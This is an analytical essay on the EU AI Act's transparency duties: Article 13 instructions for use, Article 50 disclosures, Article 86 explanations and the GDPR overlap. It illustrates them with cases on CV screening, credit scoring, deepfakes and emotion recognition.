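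A warning in the instructions may not be enough. Article 9 requires providers to run a risk management process and to eliminate or reduce risks through design, as far as technically feasible, before relying on information for deployers. A provider of CV-screening software, for example, might have to hide each score until the recruiter has opened the CV.

As written, this deals with the criticism fairly well, but the provider itself first decides which misuse is foreseeable, usually in a conformity assessment that no outsider checks. A provider with narrow instructions may face no challenge until something goes wrong and an authority asks for the file.

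### Why there is no minimum accuracy

Article 13 requires the provider to disclose how accurate its system is, and Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but neither sets a minimum figure. A critic could say that the CV-screening firm may therefore sell a program that misses 18% of suitable applicants with career gaps as long as the manual discloses this, and that the disclosure does little to help those applicants.

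The argument for leaving the number open is that the right number depends on how the system is used. Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, observe that many of the Act's provisions must be interpreted case by case, based on the system's intended use and operating environment. The CV-screening figures support this. If the law required 80% of accepted applicants to be suitable, the same program would pass in the test but fail when used by the employer. If it required 90% of all decisions to be correct, the program would pass at the employer, but so would one that rejected all 1,000 applicants, since 900 of them are unsuitable.

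Whether 50% is good enough also depends on the alternative. The employer now interviews 180 people instead of 1,000 and finds 90 of the 100 suitable ones. Many employers would accept that, but a hospital screening for cancer might not accept missing one case in ten.

A single minimum accuracy level for all high-risk systems would be a mistake, but letting each provider choose its own metrics is also hard to defend. A standard for recruitment software could require every firm to report, for each relevant group, the proportion of suitable applicants its software misses and of unsuitable applicants it accepts, without setting limits on those figures. Employers could then compare two programs, which they cannot do if one firm reports overall accuracy and the other reports a different metric. The Act leaves room for such a standard, since Article 15 requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks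 and measurement methods.

### Building on another firm's model

The CV-screening firm may pay for access to someone else's large language model instead of training its own. It is still responsible for the instructions for use, even though it does not own the system's main component.

Article 53(1)(b) requires suppliers of general-purpose models to provide documentation that enables firms building on them to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to comply with their own duties, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024) explains. Models under a free and open-source licence are exempt, except for the most powerful ones, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk. Annex XII sets out the minimum content. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 12*, the list starts with the tasks the model is meant for, the kinds of system it can be part of, the acceptable use policies and the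 release date.

Punzi and colleagues find the information required by Annex XII insufficient. It is only part of what Annex XI requires, which includes a detailed specification of the model and its training and the reasons for the main design choices. Suppliers must give that fuller information only to the authorities. The Commission's voluntary code of practice for model suppliers largely keeps this division. Suppliers can reply that the details are trade secrets and that a firm selling recruitment software hardly needs all of them.

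The suppliers have a point about much of the manual. The CV-screening firm can measure its error rates and the gap between the two groups by running the test itself, without knowing how the supplier trained the model. But it needs the supplier to tell it about the training data and, above all, about any changes. If the supplier replaces the model without telling the firm, the 8% and 18% figures will still describe the old one.

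The contract should settle this. Article 25(4) requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers on the information, technical access and other assistance the provider needs to comply fully with the Act. Since the July amendments, the European Commission's text explicitly lists AI models among the things supplied. The CV-screening firm should ask for a fixed version of the model, or at least enough warning of a change to repeat its tests, though a small firm may not have the bargaining power to get either. Under the Act, the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, can recommend voluntary contract terms, but it had not published any when Punzi and colleagues wrote in 2026.

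### What makers of certified products disclose now

Evidence on existing documentation comes mostly from radiology. Fehr, Citro and colleagues (2024), in *A trustworthy AI reality-check*, examined 14 CE-marked AI products from 13 companies, all in the medium-to-high risk class IIb under medical device law. They asked 55 questions about each product and gave 1 point for fully available information, 0.5 for partly available information and 0 for missing information. The scores ranged from 6.4% to 60.9% of the maximum, with a median of 29.1%.

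The makers disclosed least about what a deployer would have most trouble finding out. They gave at least some information on the input and output of all 14 products and had published performance results for ten. Only five products had any published results on performance across demographic groups. The makers disclosed nothing about the training data for seven products, and the maker of only one discussed the harm a wrong result could do.

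These scores do not measure how well the companies would comply with Article 13. Fehr and colleagues examined public documents, such as company websites and scientific papers, and note that hospitals may receive more. One researcher did the scoring and spent at most ten minutes on each website. Several questions, such as whether an ethics board had reviewed the product, go beyond what the article requires. The study also did not check whether the information it found was correct.

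van Leeuwen and colleagues came closer to the instructions themselves, because the manufacturers submitted or verified the statements they analysed. But those statements cover only the intended use, and the manufacturers of 46 of the 203 products they asked about did not respond. *Commercial AI for CT lung cancer screening* ran into the same obstacle, since detailed information on what certified products can do is still not public. A proper test would compare full instructions with the twelve items, and researchers may be able to run one once providers have to upload instructions to the EU's database of high-risk systems.

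## How Article 13 differs from transparency toward the public and affected people

If the CV-screening firm complies with Article 13, the recruiter learns what a score of 62 means and how often such scores are wrong. Article 13 does not entitle the candidate who got the 62 to see the instructions for use, or even to know that a program scored her.

Other articles of the Act cover transparency toward affected people and the general public. Article 50 requires firms to disclose certain kinds of AI to the people who encounter them. Article 26(11) requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them, and Article 86 gives some of them a right to an explanation.

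| Provision | Who owes what to whom | Trigger | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 13 | Provider owes the deployer interpretable output and instructions for use | The system is high-risk | 2 December 2027 (Annex III); 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
| Article 50(1) | Provider must ensure people know they are dealing with AI | The system interacts directly with people | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 50(2) | Provider must mark output so that software can detect it as artificial | The system generates or manipulates images, audio, video or text | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market before August |
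| Article 50(3) | Deployer must tell the people exposed that the system is operating | Emotion recognition or biometric categorisation | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 50(4) | Deployer must disclose to the audience that content is artificial | Deepfakes; text informing the public on matters of public interest | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 26(11) | Deployer must tell people they are subject to the system | An Annex III system makes or helps make decisions about them | 2 December 2027 |
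| Article 86 | Deployer must explain the decision to an affected person who asks | A decision based on an Annex III system has a serious effect that the person considers harmful | 2 August 2026 on paper; probably 2 December 2027 in practice |

Article 86 took effect in August with most of the Act, because it is in Chapter IX and the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that make a system high-risk are in the postponed part. A candidate rejected this month could still argue that Annex III lists recruitment software. She would probably lose, because the omnibus also moved the cut-off for older systems in Article 111(2) to the new dates, and that exemption covers deployers too.

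### The four duties in Article 50

Article 50 applies whether or not a system is high-risk. Paragraph 1 covers systems that interact directly with people, such as chatbots, voice assistants and AI agents. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), neither a line in the terms and conditions nor calling a chatbot an "assistant" is enough to inform people that they are dealing with AI. An agent that makes bookings or negotiates must also disclose for whom it is acting. The provider can omit the notice only if the interaction is so obviously with AI that there is "almost no doubt left" for an average member of the likely audience. A coding assistant available only to professional developers meets that test, but a helpdesk chatbot does not.

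Paragraph 2 requires machine-readable marks on generated or manipulated content. It exempts tools that only assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter the user's input. Paragraph 3 concerns emotion recognition, which infers feelings or intentions from biometric data such as faces, and biometric categorisation, which uses such data to sort people into groups.

Article 50(4) requires deployers to disclose deepfakes, meaning AI-generated or manipulated images, audio or video that resemble real people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. The disclosure requirement is lighter for artistic and satirical works. Deployers must also disclose AI-generated text on matters of public interest, unless it has gone through human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. Paragraphs 1 to 4 of Article 50 all have exceptions for law enforcement.

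The extra time for existing systems ran out on 2 December 2026 and covered only the marking duty, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS notes in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. The Commission published its final guidelines on 20 July, thirteen days before Article 50 took effect. That was late, though firms had had access to a draft since May, according to Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers*. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. For marking and labelling, firms must either follow a code of practice or show that their own methods are adequate, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*.

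Article 50(6) preserves the requirements for high-risk systems and other transparency duties in EU and national law. Complying with Article 50 therefore does not exempt a firm from Article 13, and several of the duties in the table can apply to one product.

### Four cases

The CV-screening program has no contact with applicants, and the European Commission considers back-end decision-support systems like this to be outside Article 50(1). The firm that provides it must give the employer instructions under Article 13, and the employer must give applicants notice and, on request, an explanation. If the employer lets the program email candidates and answer their replies without a recruiter checking the messages, Article 50(1) applies too.

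A credit-scoring system with a chatbot triggers more of the duties. Scoring creditworthiness is an Annex III use, so the provider must give the bank instructions for use. The provider must also make the chatbot identify itself as AI, and the Commission thinks periodic reminders are likely to be necessary in contexts such as financial advice. The bank must tell applicants that a high-risk system is helping to decide on their loans. An applicant who knows she is chatting with a machine may not know that a machine is also scoring her, so the bank needs to tell her both, although the Commission allows it to do so in one message.

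Suppose an advertising agency uses a deepfake tool to put a celebrity in an advert. The tool is not high-risk, so the agency has no right to instructions under Article 13. Under Article 50, the tool's provider must add a mark to the video that software can detect, and the agency must add a label that viewers can see. A client that left all decisions about AI to the agency has no duties under Article 50, and nor does a private person who makes a deepfake for a family Christmas card, though the provider must still mark the card.

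The last case is a shop that uses cameras to infer customers' moods. Emotion recognition is an Annex III use, so the provider will owe the shop instructions from December 2027. The shop already has to inform customers by the time they are first exposed to the system, so a sign at the till comes too late if the cameras cover the door. If the shop only counts smiles to compare window displays, Article 26(11) requires no further notice, because the system doesn't help make decisions about particular people. If the system picks out shoppers for a guard to follow, the shop must also notify them under Article 26(11). The shop should exclude cashiers from the analysis, since the Act bans emotion recognition in the workplace except for medical or safety reasons.

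### The people Article 13 leaves out

Article 13 applies to three of these systems but gives no information directly to the applicant, the borrower or the shopper. Critics can fairly object that it provides the least information to the people with the most at stake. They can also object that it barely mentions the individuals who use the systems, such as recruiters and doctors. The article refers to "deployers", which are usually organisations, and leaves them to pass the information on to these users.

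*The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues, 2026) examines both gaps in a system under development for intensive care. When a unit is full and a new patient needs a bed, a coordinator must choose who can move to another ward. Experienced clinicians rely on judgement that assistant doctors may not have yet. The system is a neural network trained on patient data from 2017 to 2024. From readings such as heart rate and oxygen saturation, it predicts how much longer a patient will need to stay and how likely the patient is to die or be readmitted. It does not recommend whom to move. A heat map shows the clinician which five factors most affected the predicted stay, hour by hour.

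The team consisted of two people from the company developing the system, two specialists in the AI Act and a professor who served as external auditor. They held a workshop with clinicians, interviewed some of them and followed one on rounds. Between March 2024 and January 2025, they compared what each party needed from the system with what the Act requires.

Hummel and colleagues treat the developers as the provider and hospital management as the deployer. Clinicians read the predictions, and patients are affected by them. The Act sets out detailed duties for the developers and management, but it has no consistent term for the clinicians, and the patients have no say in how the system works. Hummel and colleagues conclude that explanation methods designed around users could fill this gap, partly by helping clinicians and patients discuss a prediction.

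The mapping is convincing, but the study did not measure whether the heat map improved transfer decisions or patients' understanding. Two of the five authors work for the developer.

The complaint about clinicians is the weaker of the two. A hospital can interpret an output only through its staff, so instructions that management understood but the doctor on duty did not would hardly comply with Article 13. Article 14 also requires providers to design systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits. The complaint about patients is harder to answer using Article 13 alone, and the usual reply is that other rules protect patients.

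### Notice, explanation and data protection

The protection starts with notice under Article 26(11), because people won't ask for an explanation of a system they don't know about. According to the Act's preamble, the notice should include the system's purpose and the type of decisions it makes, and mention the right to an explanation.

Article 86 entitles an affected person to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must be based on the system's output, but a human may have made it. It must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right does not cover critical infrastructure, and EU or national law can restrict it. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right.

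The rights to notice and explanation apply only to Annex III systems, so the intensive-care patient might not have them. Hummel and colleagues place their system in Annex III, as a tool for evaluating eligibility for healthcare, but find it unclear whether it is also a medical device. If it were high-risk only as a medical device, under Annex I, the hospital would still receive instructions, but the patient would have no right to notice or explanation under these two articles, despite needing an explanation just as much.

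People assessed by older programs may also lack these rights. The European Parliament and Council explain in the omnibus's preamble that the exemption depends on when the first unit of a model reached the market. An employer could therefore buy an old, unchanged screening program for the first time in 2029 without its applicants gaining either right.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) fills part of the gap and already applies. Under Article 15(1)(h), people subject to solely automated decisions can ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), after a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles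 actually applied to their data. Explaining how far different data would have changed the result could be enough, but providing a complex formula would not. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the authority or court, which decides how much the person may see.

The main limit is that the decision must be solely automated. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA (C-634/21, 2023), the court treated a credit score as itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A recruiter who rejects everyone scoring below 70 without reading their CVs is probably in a similar position to that lender. If the recruiter reads every CV and uses the score as one factor, the position is different, and Article 86 is more useful to applicants.

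### When the provider has supplied too little

Suppose that recruiter invites only candidates who score 70 or more, and the candidate with 62 asks for an explanation. The employer can describe the program's role without help from the firm. The main elements of the decision are harder to explain, because the score decided the outcome and the candidate will want to know why she got 62. On the narrower reading of Article 13, the firm does not have to give reasons for individual scores, so the employer might have none to pass on.

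Neither Article 86 nor the GDPR exempts deployers whose supplier told them too little. The employer could run the CV again with a degree added and report that the score rises to 75. This is close to what the Court of Justice suggested, but a single rerun can mislead. Günther and colleagues give the example of a 32-year-old whose bank refuses her a loan and advises her to raise her account balance from $4,000 to $14,000. She saves $5,000 a year and reapplies at 34. With a complex model, the advice may no longer hold, simply because she is two years older.

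On the explanation card Günther and colleagues propose for such cases, based on German credit data, the applicant reads that savings above 100 Deutschmarks will get her the loan as long as she doesn't open a checking account, and that a change of job may alter the decision. The provider has the extensive access to the model needed to work out such limits, but the deployer may not. They suggest that deployers could build their Article 86 explanations from cards supplied under Article 13.

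The reply to the critics depends largely on what the employer gets from the firm, and Article 13 does not oblige the firm to answer questions about one candidate. The GDPR helps if the firm hosts the program and processes CVs on the employer's behalf, because their contract must then require the firm to assist with access requests as far as possible. Otherwise the employer should settle what the firm will provide before it buys. If it can't get reasons for individual scores, it can have recruiters read every CV and reach their own decisions, which they can explain.

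### Who can contest a decision

Article 13 gives the candidate no way to challenge her rejection, so *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* is wrong to skip these steps and treat the article as a basis for contesting decisions. She can report defective instructions to the authorities under Article 85, but that does not reopen her application.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right to contest a solely automated decision that is allowed because of a contract or their consent. They can also demand human intervention and give their point of view. An explanation under Article 86 of the AI Act may help someone bring a challenge, for instance under discrimination law, but the article does not itself create a right to have the decision changed.

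The paper's experiment is more relevant to Article 86. Five language models had to justify fixed decisions about people who differed only in demographic details, usually signalled by a name. The explanations differed in length, tone and certainty. The main test counts differences in either direction, so on its own it cannot show that any group gets worse explanations. Still, an employer that answers Article 86 requests with machine-written text should check that rejected candidates get equally useful answers.

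### What the public can read in the EU database

The rejected candidate may still be able to read the instructions for use. Providers of most Annex III systems must register them in an EU database, and Section A of Annex VIII requires each registration to include the instructions in electronic form. The candidate, a journalist or a rival firm could then look up the error rates for people with career gaps, if the CV-screening firm disclosed them.

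The requirement to submit instructions for use to the EU database does not cover systems that are high-risk only under Annex I, so researchers will be able to compare the instructions for recruitment programs there, but not those for most certified radiology products. Critical infrastructure systems go into national registers instead. Annex VIII also exempts providers of systems used for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control from submitting instructions, and the entries for these systems are in a non-public section of the database.

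The omnibus did not change the rule on instructions. Its changes to Annex VIII concern providers that consider their Annex III system exempt from the high-risk rules because it poses no significant risk. They must still register the system and state which exemption they rely on, but they no longer have to publish a summary of their reasons or list the member states where the system is available. Authorities can still ask for the full assessment.

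Some secrecy may be justified, since a published manual could help people evade a border-control system. But the exemption covers the whole manual, including error rates for different groups, which would rarely help anyone do that. Asylum seekers can't switch to another authority that uses a better system, so they need those figures more than most job applicants do.
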